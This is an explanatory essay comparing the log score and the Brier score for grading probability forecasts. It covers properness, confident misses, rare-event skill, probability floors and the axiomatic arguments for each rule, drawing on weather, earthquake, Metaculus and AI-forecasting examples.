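# Log score versus Brier score: which rule should judge probability forecasts?

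## How the two scores work and what they have in common

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to an event, such as rain tomorrow or an earthquake in a given district within five years. A scoring rule is a formula that turns that number and the outcome into a grade. Grades averaged over many questions can be used to compare forecasters or the statistical models that produce forecasts. Infinitely many formulas would work reasonably well, but two dominate in practice. The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and the log score takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

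Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 99%, and it doesn't happen. Under the Brier score, their penalties are 0.81 and 0.98, so the second is about a fifth larger. Under the log score, the penalties are 2.30 and 4.61, so the second is exactly twice as large. Most of the dispute between the two rules comes from this difference, though they also have a lot in common.

### The formulas, and two traps in reading them

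Write q for the forecast, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then, for a yes-or-no question:

- Brier score = (q − x)²
- Log score = −ln q if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it does not

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Under both rules, a perfect forecast scores 0 and lower is better. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and a forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores infinity. Critics of the log score dispute this penalty. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 per question on the Brier score and 0.69 on the log score, whatever happens, so those figures are useful reference points.

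Papers differ on the sign of the scores. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a standard reference, treats scores as rewards, so higher is better and log scores for yes-or-no questions are zero or negative. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that most of the more recent papers treat them as penalties. The same forecast can therefore have a log score of −2.30 in one paper and 2.30 in another. The names also vary. Economists call the Brier rule, with its sign reversed, the quadratic score. Meteorologists sometimes call the log score the ignorance score, and in machine learning it is called log loss. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software, notes that the log score is also the basis of the cross-entropy loss for classifiers.

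The second trap is a factor of two, and it goes back to the origin of the Brier score. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, wanted a grading scheme that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system" by announcing something other than what they expected. The 1950 formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so a rain forecast collects one gap for "rain" and another for "no rain". On a yes-or-no question those two gaps are always equal. The total is therefore 2(q − x)², as Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, also find when they work through the yes-or-no case, and it runs from 0 to 2. Brier's own example, ten actual forecasts of rain, came out at 0.19, which is 0.095 on the modern yes-or-no scale. Anyone comparing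 Brier scores across papers should check which version each paper uses. (With three or more possible outcomes the Brier and log scores differ in a further way, which yes-or-no questions hide.)

I. J. Good proposed the log score two years later, in 1952, as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. His paper, *Rational Decisions* (reprinted 1992), grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society.

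### Why plain distance will not do

Grading a forecast by its unsquared distance from the outcome is flawed, though it looks fair and is simpler than the log or Brier score. Under this method, a forecast of 60% scores 0.4 if the event happens and 0.6 if it does not.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of snow is 60%, and the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Reporting q gives an average penalty of 0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.6 − 0.2q, which falls as q rises. The average penalty is 0.48 for an honest report of 60% but 0.40 for a report of 100%, so the forecaster does best by claiming a certainty they do not have. *Scoring Rules*, Zhang and Ding's notes for a course on forecasting, uses the same 60% example with points instead of penalties. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), another set of teaching notes, includes the general result as an exercise. Under plain distance,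 anyone who thinks an event more likely than not should say 100%, and anyone who thinks it less likely than not should say 0%. A forecaster who can tell a 60% chance from a 95% chance then has a reason to hide that skill, since the best report for both is 100%.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. The plain distance between forecast and outcome fails that test, and so do some practical measures, such as trading profit. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, contrasts the Brier score with trading profit, which an agent can raise by betting heavily on near-certain events without forecasting any better.

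Both the Brier score and the log score give forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. Lower scores are better under both rules. If a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance, the average Brier score is 0.24 for reporting 60%, 0.28 for reporting 80% and 0.40 for reporting 100%. The average log scores for the same reports are 0.67, 0.78 and infinity. Reporting less than 60% also worsens both averages.

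Suppose a forecaster who believes an event has probability p raises the forecast q by a tiny amount. The score improves if the event happens and worsens if it doesn't. Under plain distance, the gain and the loss are always the same size, so a forecaster who thinks the event is more likely than not does best to forecast 100%. Under the Brier score, the gain is proportional to 2(1 − q), which shrinks as the forecast approaches 100%, and the loss is proportional to 2q, which grows. Weighted by the forecaster's belief, they cancel when p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which is true only when q = p. Under the log score, the gain is proportional to 1/q and the loss to 1/(1 − q). With the same weighting, they cancel when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is also true only when q = p.

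Zhang and Ding reverse this argument, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. They look for a reward f, paid on the probability given to the actual outcome, whose rate of change f′ satisfies p × f′(p) = (1 − p) × f′(1 − p). One natural choice is f′(p) = 1 − p, which makes both sides p(1 − p) and leads to the quadratic rule. Another is f′(p) = 1/p, which makes both sides 1 and leads to the log rule. The two scores are therefore about the simplest solutions to the same equation, and because both reward honest forecasts, honesty is no reason to prefer one over the other.

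Strict properness only guarantees that the true probabilities score best on average, so a less accurate forecaster can still win a short contest. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on questions whose true probability is 50%. On the Brier score, that forecaster loses an average of only 0.01 per question to a rival who knows the true probabilities. The weaker forecaster still has about a 16% chance of finishing ahead after 100 questions, and about 2% after 400. The log score would barely change those odds, because it roughly doubles both the average loss, to 0.02, and the typical swing from luck.

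### What each forecast costs when the event happens

The table gives the penalty under each rule for five forecasts of an event that happens. If the event does not happen, the same penalties apply to the probability the forecast gave to "no".

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

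Scores can be compared down a column but not across a row, because each rule's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves a rule strictly proper and every ranking unchanged. With logarithms to base 2, for example, a log score of 4.61 would be 6.64. The fact that 4.61 is bigger than 0.980 therefore doesn't show that the log score is harsher.

Lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% for an event that happens raises the Brier penalty by about a fifth and doubles the log penalty. Lowering it again to 0.1% adds only 0.018 to the Brier penalty, because the forecast was already nearly as far from the outcome as it could be. The log penalty rises by 2.30 with each tenfold cut in the probability, so it has no upper limit. The two penalties therefore differ most for confident misses, meaning forecasts near 0% for something that happens or near 100% for something that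 does not.

### What a wrong probability costs on average

The table shows scores for a single outcome. To judge a way of forecasting, we also need the average score over the possible outcomes. Let p now be the true probability of the event and q the forecast. The expected loss is how much worse q scores, on average, than a forecast of p would.

For the Brier score, the event happens with probability p and costs (1 − q)², and it fails to happen with probability 1 − p and costs q². The average is

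p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q. It is the average score of someone who reports the true probability, so it measures how unpredictable the event is rather than the forecaster's skill. Subtracting it leaves an expected loss of (p − q)².

Brier's ten rain forecasts provide a check. It rained on three of the occasions, and Brier calculated that a forecaster who always said 30% would have scored 0.42, while one who always said 20% would have scored 0.44. Halving both gives the modern figures, 0.21 and 0.22. The 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7, the unavoidable part, and the extra 0.01 is the square of the ten-percentage-point error.

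For the log score the average is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Someone who reports the true probability still scores −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, a quantity that information theorists call the Shannon entropy. The difference is the expected loss:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) compares two forecasting models by the plain difference in their log scores, because the expected score separates into entropy and this divergence. The entropy depends only on the weather, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

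The two expected losses look unrelated, but for small errors they are nearly the same thing. At q = p the log score's expected loss is zero and its slope is zero, so what matters close by is its curvature, which is 1/(p(1 − p)). Half the curvature times the squared error gives

expected log loss ≈ (p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)).

That is the Brier loss multiplied by 1/(2p(1 − p)). The multiplier is 2 when the true probability is 50% and 2.4 at 30% or 70%. Because a constant multiplier would not change how forecasts rank, and this one is nearly constant over that range, the two rules nearly agree there for small errors. The multiplier rises to 5.6 at 10% or 90%, about 50 at 1% or 99%, and about 500 at 0.1% or 99.9%. When Serafini and colleagues plotted both rules for an earthquake with a true probability of 0.1%, they had to rescale the Brier curve to match the log curve's curvature so that readers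 could compare the two by eye. MacKay describes the contrast as a difference in sensitivity, which is the same at every true probability for the Brier score but rises steeply towards 0% and 100% for the log score.

For example, forecasting 49% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss and 0.0002 to the expected log loss. Forecasting 4% when the true probability is 5% adds the same amount to the Brier loss but 0.0012 to the log loss, six times as much. The approximation is close here, at 0.0011, but it becomes inaccurate when the error is large relative to the probability. For a forecast of 1% when the true probability is 5%, it gives 0.017, while the exact figure is 0.041.

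When probabilities are far from 50%, the two rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose the true probability is 10%, one forecaster says 1% and another says 20%. Their expected Brier losses, in excess of what a 10% forecast would incur, are 0.0081 and 0.0100, so the 1% forecast scores slightly better. The corresponding log losses are 0.144 and 0.037, so the 1% forecast scores worse, with about four times the loss. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that a strictly proper rule guarantees that the true probability scores best in the long run, but two such rules can keep ranking imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

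## Confident misses and rare events

Suppose two forecasters each give probabilities for the same 100 events, and 98 of the events happen. Forecaster A says 99.9% every time, and forecaster B says 95% every time. A has the better Brier score (0.0200 against 0.0205), but B has the better log score (0.110 against 0.139). The table breaks down each score.

| Forecaster and score | Total from 98 hits | Total from 2 misses | Average over 100 |
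|---|---|---|---|
| A, Brier | 0.0001 | 1.996 | 0.0200 |
| B, Brier | 0.245 | 1.805 | 0.0205 |
| A, log | 0.10 | 13.82 | 0.139 |
| B, log | 5.03 | 5.99 | 0.110 |

Under both scores, A gains a little on each hit and loses a lot on each miss. Under the Brier score, A gains a total of 0.245 on the hits and loses 0.191 on the misses, finishing ahead. Under the log score, A gains 4.93 and loses 7.82, finishing behind.

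A was overconfident and B was underconfident. Against the observed miss rate of 2%, B's 5% was three percentage points too high and A's 0.1% was 1.9 points too low, so A was closer in absolute terms, which is what the Brier score measures. A was much further off in relative terms, because its figure was a twentieth of the observed rate, while B's was two and a half times that rate. If the events were independent, a run of 100 would have two or more misses only about once in 200 runs under A's probabilities, and two or fewer about once in eight runs under B's. The record is stronger evidence against A's probabilities than against B's, so the log score seems to give the more sensible ranking here.

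A and B break even at a miss rate of about 1.27% on the log score and 2.55% on the Brier score, which is halfway between the two forecasters' figures. The scores give different winners only between those two rates. With one miss instead of two, A wins on both scores, and with three misses B does.

### Is 0% a better forecast than 25%?

In *The problem with the Brier score*, a short paper first circulated in 2004, Jewson (2018) asked meteorologists to abandon the Brier score because of a starker case. An event has a true chance of 10%, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 25%. Their average Brier scores are 0.1000 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who says 0% wins. Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, whereas the 25% forecast is merely too high. A 0% forecast also beats a forecast of 1 in 400 when the true chance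 is 1 in 1,000.

Both examples follow from a general result in Serafini and colleagues' earthquake study. If the true chance is below 50%, a forecast of 0% has a better average Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. The same problem arises with small nonzero forecasts, which matters because a careful forecaster might never give exactly 0%. For the 10% event, the log score ranks a forecast of 25% above every forecast below about 2.3%, while the Brier score ranks it below all of them.

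Jewson admits that this is an appeal to intuition, not a proof, and proposes ranking forecasters by likelihood, the probability that each gave to the whole set of observed outcomes. This produces the same ranking as the log score. But Jewson wrongly states that likelihood favours the 25% forecast in every possible sample, when it does so only once the event has occurred.

Suppose the event fails to happen ten times in a row. The forecaster who said 0% gave that record a probability of 1, and the one who said 25% gave it 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06, so 0% wins on likelihood as well. Such a run has a 35% chance if the event's true probability is 10%, and a 1-in-1,000 event has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 forecasts. The first occurrence permanently reduces the 0% forecaster's likelihood to zero. Jewson is still right about the long-run average, because the expected log score of the 0%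 forecast is infinite, but over a short record of rare events the reckless forecaster can rank first on either score.

Rafael Harth made a broader version of the complaint in a comment on habryka's (2020) *Open & Welcome Thread* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Harth argued that if an event happens, having given it odds of 1:1,000 is much worse than 1:100, and 1:10,000 is much worse again, so the penalty should have no limit. The Brier score barely separates those three forecasts, while the log score adds about the same penalty at each step. habryka agreed, guessing that the Brier score is popular partly because it lets people pretend that scores on different sets of questions are comparable. Nuño Sempere replied that nobody can pay forecasters money under a rule with unlimited penalties, and that a rule should perhaps be somewhat forgiving.

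### The case against an unlimited penalty

The best-known argument for a more forgiving rule comes from economics. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, wanted to compare theories that assign probabilities to the results of experiments. Under the log score, a theory that assigns 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, however well it does elsewhere. Replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't fully solve this, because the choice between, say, 0.00001 and 0.0000000001 is close to arbitrary yet can decide the comparison. Selten preferred the quadratic rule, which also satisfies a symmetry condition that the log score fails.

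The arbitrary choice between tiny probabilities has little effect on the expected log score, but a large effect on the score if the event happens. Suppose the true probability is 0.00001 and a forecaster says 0.0000000001. This error adds only about 0.0001 per question to the expected loss, because the event happens on average once in 100,000 questions. If it does happen, the loss is 23.0 instead of 11.5.

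In a contest of 100 questions, the extra 11.5 adds 0.115 to the average score. The forecaster in MacKay's example, who was ten percentage points off on coin-flip questions, lost only about 0.02 on each. A forecaster who makes that mistake on the other 99 questions but gives the larger of the two tiny probabilities would therefore usually beat a rival who is perfect on the 99 but gives the smaller one. Under the Brier score, choosing between the two tiny probabilities changes the penalty by 0.00002, even when the event happens.

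Selten's objection is therefore strong for single comparisons but weak for long-run averages. A forecaster who says 0.00001 when the truth is 0.0000000001 has an expected loss of about 0.00001, a tenth of the loss from the opposite mistake, so anyone without grounds for choosing between the two is safer picking the larger number. This precaution is more useful for a person making forecasts than for a theory that implies exactly zero, which was closer to Selten's problem.

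### How much foresight on rare events is worth

The two scores also differ in how much they reward skill on rare events, even when nobody makes a confident miss. If events of a given kind happen 50% of the time, a forecaster who always states that base rate averages 0.25 on the Brier score. If they happen only 5% of the time, a forecaster who always states the base rate averages 0.0475 without knowing anything about individual cases, so even perfect forecasts would improve the score by only 0.0475.

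*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a benchmark of 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% on every coin flip. The other says 5% on every rare-event question and has modest skill on the coin flips, which lowers its Brier score there from 0.25 to 0.15. The first forecaster averages 0.125 overall and the second about 0.099, so the second wins.

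Redoing the example with the log score requires assuming that the second forecaster is calibrated, so that events given 80% happen 80% of the time, and is equally confident on every coin flip. A Brier score of 0.15 then corresponds to forecasts of about 82% or 18%. The overall log scores are about 0.347 for the rare-event expert and 0.338 for the coin-flip forecaster, so the coin-flip forecaster still scores better, but the gap nearly closes.

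The result is close. If the base rate were 6% instead of 5%, the rare-event expert would win on the log score and still lose on the Brier score. But if the second forecaster's confidence varied between coin flips, the same Brier score would correspond to a lower log score, and that forecaster's lead would be larger.

Paleka and colleagues also claim, more generally, that under the Brier score no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. With equal numbers of each kind of question, this is true only for events rarer than about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% improves the Brier score by 0.01 per question, and perfect foresight on 1% events improves it by 0.0099. The log score improves by 0.020 and 0.056 respectively, so under that rule the rare-event skill is worth almost three times as much.

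Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, because each measure weights skill differently. *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026), which forecasts strong winds and heavy rain in southeastern France, reports the log score alongside an adjusted Brier score, the "Brier Skill Score". To calculate it, they divide the forecaster's Brier score by that of a forecaster who always states the base rate, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who always states the base rate gets 0.

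If the benchmark's designers calculated this skill score separately for the two halves and averaged the results, the rare-event expert would get 0.5 and the coin-flip forecaster 0.2, reversing their ranking. But dividing by 0.0475 multiplies every penalty on the rare questions by 21, so a confident miss there can again dominate the total.

### A test with earthquake forecasts

Earthquake forecasters work almost entirely with rare events. They divide a region into cells and give the probability, usually well below 1%, that at least one earthquake above a certain size will strike each cell in a given period. Serafini and colleagues used simulations to measure how often each score identified the better of two such forecasts.

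In their simplest test, Serafini and colleagues used 10,000 cells, all with the same true probability. One forecast was 0.1% for every cell, comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck. The other forecast was a third of that. They declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the average difference in score excluded zero.

| True probability | Score | Right forecast wins | No winner | Wrong forecast wins |
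|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 20.8% | 79.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Log | 30.3% | 69.6% | 0.05% |
| 0.033% | Brier | 15.5% | 84.5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.033% | Log | 15.5% | 84.5% | under 0.01% |

When the higher forecast, 0.1%, was right, it won in 30% of runs on the log score and 21% on the Brier score. At that probability, about ten cells should have an earthquake. The 0.1% forecast won on the log score if at least 12 cells did, and on the Brier score if at least 13 did, so the log score's advantage comes only from runs with exactly 12 such cells. The log score isn't generally better at separating forecasts. With 20,000 cells, it found a winner more often than the Brier score when the higher forecast was right, but less often when the lower one was. With 5,000 cells, the two scores performed identically.

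In most runs, there were too few earthquakes for either score to separate forecasts that differed by a factor of three. Using an improper rule was a far bigger problem. Serafini and colleagues also tested one such rule, a betting-style score that seismologists had used to compare forecasts with a reference model. When the true probability was 0.1% and the reference model's figure was five times too high, the wrong forecast won 33% of the time and the right one almost never won.

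A second simulation shows a much larger disagreement between the Brier and log scores. Serafini and colleagues treated a published five-year forecast for Italy, covering 8,993 cells, as the truth, and scored copies in which every probability was multiplied by a constant factor. On the Brier score, a copy with probabilities 1,000 times too small beats one with probabilities four times too large. The log score reverses that ranking. For probabilities this small, the overestimating copy has about nine times the expected Brier loss of the underestimating one, but only a little over a quarter of its expected log loss.

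Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. That is reasonable, but they also note that a few observations can have too much influence on unbounded, likelihood-based comparisons, a concern close to Selten's.

### Limiting the forecast or limiting the score

A floor keeps the log score from becoming infinite by limiting either the probabilities that forecasters may submit or the penalty they receive. Only a limit on probabilities mostly preserves the incentive to forecast honestly, though the two look almost the same.

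Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a floor of the first kind. The forecasting platform accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Its Baseline score is a log score with the sign reversed, rescaled so that a 50% forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. A forecast at the wrong limit gets −897, the worst possible score. The average was +13 as of November 2023, so one such miss cancels the gains from about 69 average questions. On questions about dates or quantities, where a forecast is a probability curve, Metaculus adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve to prevent extreme scores.

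Even inside these limits, extreme forecasts are risky. Metaculus points out that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. The Brier score is also lopsided, with the same move gaining about 0.0001 or losing 0.018. The move improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 99.45% on the Brier score, or about 99.6% on the log score.

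Grading mistakes are another reason to have a floor. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool settled automatically written questions, and they show that with such errors a forecaster can get a better log score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting the true probability. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance and graders record the wrong answer 1% of the time. The chance of a recorded "yes" is then about 1.1%. Under the log score, an honest forecast of 0.1% has an expected loss about 0.016 higher than a forecast of 1.1%, nearly as much as a ten-point error adds on a coin flip. Under the Brier score, the difference is 0.0001, a hundredth of what the ten-point error adds.

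Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ALPHABET* what goes wrong with a floor of the second kind. They trained a language model to search for news and forecast events, using its scores as rewards. Their main experiments used the Brier score, which needs no floor. In a side experiment with the log score, they treated any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%, which capped the penalty at 6.91.

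Capping the log score's penalty at 6.91 makes the score improper. Suppose a model estimates that an event has a 0.05% chance. If the event happens, the penalty is 6.91 whether the forecast was 0.05% or 0%. If it does not happen, the penalty is 0.0005 for a forecast of 0.05% and zero for a forecast of 0%. Reporting 0% is therefore never worse and almost always slightly better.

The counterexample in Ye and colleagues covers beliefs below the 0.1% floor, but the problem extends to slightly higher beliefs. At a belief of 0.2%, an honest report has an average penalty of 0.0144, while a report of 0% has one of 0.0138. Below the break-even point of about 0.27%, a forecaster does best by reporting 0%. The gain is tiny on any one question, but it rewards the kind of overconfidence that the log score is supposed to discourage.

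A limit on the forecast avoids this because it applies to both outcomes. On Metaculus, someone who believes an event has a 0.05% chance has to forecast at least 0.1%, so if the event doesn't happen, they are scored as if they had given that outcome 99.9%, not 99.95%. Their best option is 0.1%, the permitted forecast closest to their belief. Anyone whose belief lies within the limits still gets the best expected score by reporting it exactly.

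Limits also prevent forecasters from showing skill beyond them. This hardly matters when the limits are as wide as those on Metaculus. If someone knows that the chance is 0.01% but has to say 0.1%, their expected log loss rises by about 0.0007. Tighter limits matter more. Ye and colleagues compared their model with another forecasting agent whose yes-or-no forecasts had to stay between 5% and 95%. For an event with a 0.1% chance, that restriction raises the expected log loss by at least 0.046, more than twice as much as a ten-point error on a coin flip does, but it can raise the expected Brier score by as little as 0.0024.

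## Arguments from principle: likelihood, symmetry and the decisions a forecast serves

On a single yes-or-no question, whoever gave the actual outcome more probability wins under both scores. This is not always true with three or more possible outcomes. MacKay illustrates this with an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. Forecaster C gives a Brazil win 50%, a draw 30% and a Brazil loss 20%. Forecaster D gives 55%, 45% and 0%.

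MacKay adds up the squared gaps for all three outcomes and halves the total, which keeps the Brier score on the same scale as for yes-or-no forecasts. C gets ½(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.19 and D gets ½(0.45² + 0.45² + 0²) = 0.20, so C wins despite giving the actual result less probability. D wins on the log score, 0.60 to 0.69.

C gets a better Brier score than D because C spread the remaining 50% over two outcomes, while D put it all on the draw. The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and scoring rules with this property are called local. On a yes-or-no question every scoring rule is local, because a forecast of 55% for "yes" fixes 45% for "no".

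### Should the outcomes that didn't happen count?

Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, sought ways to score students who give a probability to each possible answer on a test. They proved that with three or more answers, the log score is the only local rule that is strictly proper, apart from changes of scale. Their proof assumed that the penalty varies smoothly with the probability, but McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary.

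With the assumption, the proof is short, because it extends the condition that Zhang and Ding use for yes-or-no questions, p × f′(p) = (1 − p) × f′(1 − p). That condition links only p and 1 − p, so the Brier score and many other rules satisfy it. With three outcomes, the same reasoning requires p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂) = p₃f′(p₃) for almost any probabilities, so x × f′(x) must be the same number for every x, which is true only of the logarithm and its multiples.

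This result supports the log score only if locality is worth having. McCutcheon argues that it is, using an example with a coin and a die, both of unknown bias. The die is rolled only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%. Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of landing six, so she gives "tails and six" 10% and "tails and not six" 20%. Beatrice thinks the chance is one in two and gives 15% to each. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier score is 0.0700, which is worse than Beatrice's 0.0675 only because they disagreed about the die, which was not rolled.

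Amy's complaint about that one result is fair, but the Brier score doesn't mislead in the long run. If she is right about both the coin and the die, she loses to Beatrice by 0.0025 whenever the coin lands heads, but gains enough on tails to be 0.0025 ahead on average. Scoring untested opinions therefore adds noise to the comparison but doesn't bias it.

The noise can be large. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) shows that common non-local rules sometimes favour a forecast that gave the actual outcome less probability than its rival did, and that the ratio between the two probabilities can be arbitrarily large. In a ten-horse race, one forecaster might give the eventual winner 10% and a single other horse 90%, while another gives the winner 1% and the other nine horses 11% each. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.54 against 0.81, despite giving the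 winner a tenth as much probability.

Someone who likes the Brier score could accept that result, because the first forecaster was 90% sure of the wrong horse. Anyone who acted on that advice has reason to complain, which the log score doesn't reflect. Du concedes that locality by itself doesn't settle which kind of rule is better. The idea that forecasters deserve credit for near misses doesn't support the Brier score, which treats probability placed on 19°C and on 5°C alike if the temperature turns out to be 20°C.

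### Likelihood and betting

The log score's link to likelihood, which Jewson relied on, applies to yes-or-no questions too. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the probabilities of independent events multiply and that logarithms turn this product into a sum. The total log score is therefore minus the logarithm of the likelihood. This also holds for events that aren't independent if the forecaster updates after each outcome, because the probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

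If a statistician at first trusts two forecasters equally and thinks one of them has the true probabilities, the difference in their total log scores gives the updated odds. In the earlier example of 98 hits and two misses, the totals were about 13.9 for the forecaster who always said 99.9% and 11.0 for the one who always said 95%. The difference of 2.9 gives odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of the 95% forecaster. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits Robert Winkler with the point that only the log score is consistent with this way of weighting experts.

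Selten knew about the link to likelihood and still didn't recommend the log score. That isn't unreasonable, because the odds of 18 to 1 compare the two forecasters as possible sources of the data, and usually neither one's probabilities produced it. A theory that gets one tiny probability wrong, the case behind Selten's complaint about oversensitivity, can have almost no chance of being exactly true and still be the most useful theory available.

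A more practical argument is that the log score doesn't depend on how an organiser groups the questions. McCutcheon compares two forecasters on whether it will rain in New York and Tokyo. Both treat rain in the two cities as independent. One gives a probability of 1/2 for each city, and the other gives 1/3 for New York and 4/5 for Tokyo. It rains in both.

| Method | Says 1/2 and 1/2 | Says 1/3 and 4/5 |
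|---|---|---|
| Brier, two questions added together | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Brier, one question with four outcomes | 0.375 | 0.422 |
| Log, either way | 1.386 | 1.322 |

The second forecaster gets the better Brier score if the organiser asks about the cities separately, but the first does if the organiser asks about all four combinations at once. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 2⁶³ possible sets of results. The log score for the whole tournament needs only the 63 forecasts for the matches that took place, while the corresponding Brier score also needs probabilities for every set of results that did not occur.

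MacKay considers this the reason that the log score is the natural one. If a local penalty f must give the same total whether a forecast is scored whole or in steps, then f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), which again leaves only logarithms. But a Brier user can reasonably ask why the total should be the same. In a contest with a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, nobody combines the questions, so the inconsistency never arises. The argument is stronger where the division into questions is arbitrary, as it is for a tournament or a week of weather.

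Another argument comes from betting. Roulston's *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"* describes a casino that sets fair odds from its own probabilities and a gambler who disagrees with them. To make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, the gambler should divide it among the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities, a strategy called Kelly betting. Each bet then multiplies the gambler's money by the gambler's probability for the actual outcome divided by the casino's.

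If C from the football example sets the odds and D bets this way, Brazil's win multiplies D's money by 0.55/0.50 = 1.10. The logarithm of 1.10 is 0.095, which is the gap between their log scores. Had Brazil lost, D would have been ruined, which is what an infinite penalty means here. The money of a Kelly bettor who has the true probabilities grows at an average rate equal to the casino's expected log loss. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and can bet at even odds, should stake 20% of their money on heads each time and can expect growth of about 2% per toss.

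This gives the log score a concrete unit, but only for people who reinvest everything at fair odds. MacKay warns that Kelly betting is risky for anyone who overestimates their advantage, and notes that many bettors therefore hold some money back. A bettor who always keeps half in cash can't lose more than half on one match, so an infinite penalty overstates their loss. Most people who use a weather forecast risk an even smaller share of their wealth on it.

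Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, argues to meteorologists from three requirements that only the log score meets: additivity, locality and strict properness. Benedetti also argues that for single events the Brier score is a second-order approximation to the log score.

Expanding the log score around a forecast of 50% gives one such approximation, which is twice the Brier score plus 0.19. If the event happens, a 60% forecast scores 0.51 under both the approximation and the log score. A 10% forecast scores 1.81 under the approximation and 2.30 under the log score, and a 1% forecast scores 2.15 and 4.61. The approximation is therefore close near 50%, where the choice of score hardly matters, but well below the log score for confident misses. Someone who thinks the log score penalizes those misses too heavily will see the difference as an improvement rather than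 an error.

### Should a mistake cost the same in both directions?

The case for the Brier score from first principles rests mainly on symmetry. Selten set out four axioms:

- Renumbering the outcomes does not change the score.
- Adding an outcome with a forecast of 0% does not change the score if that outcome doesn't occur.
- The score is strictly proper.
- The expected loss from forecasting p when the truth is q equals the expected loss from forecasting q when the truth is p.

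Selten called the last axiom neutrality and proved that only the quadratic rule satisfies all four. The log score satisfies all but neutrality. According to Bickel, the statistician Leonard Savage had already shown in 1971 that the quadratic rule is the only one with a symmetric loss on yes-or-no questions.

In each row of the table below, one probability is true and the other is the forecast.

| Pair of probabilities | Brier loss, either way round | Log loss if the higher is true | Log loss if the lower is true |
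|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 0.0625 | 0.144 | 0.131 |
| 1% and 10% | 0.0081 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 0% and 10% | 0.0100 | infinite | 0.105 |

Selten argued that if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, a fair measure of how far the wrong one is from the truth shouldn't favour either. The last row shows how much this assumes. A theory that puts the chance at 0% when the truth is 10% is refuted the first time the event happens, but if it puts the chance at 10% when the truth is 0%, it takes 22 non-events for the evidence against it to reach 10 to 1. Anyone who agrees with Jewson that a 0% forecast of a 10% event is a disaster has already rejected Selten's neutrality, and his theorem gives them no reason to reconsider.

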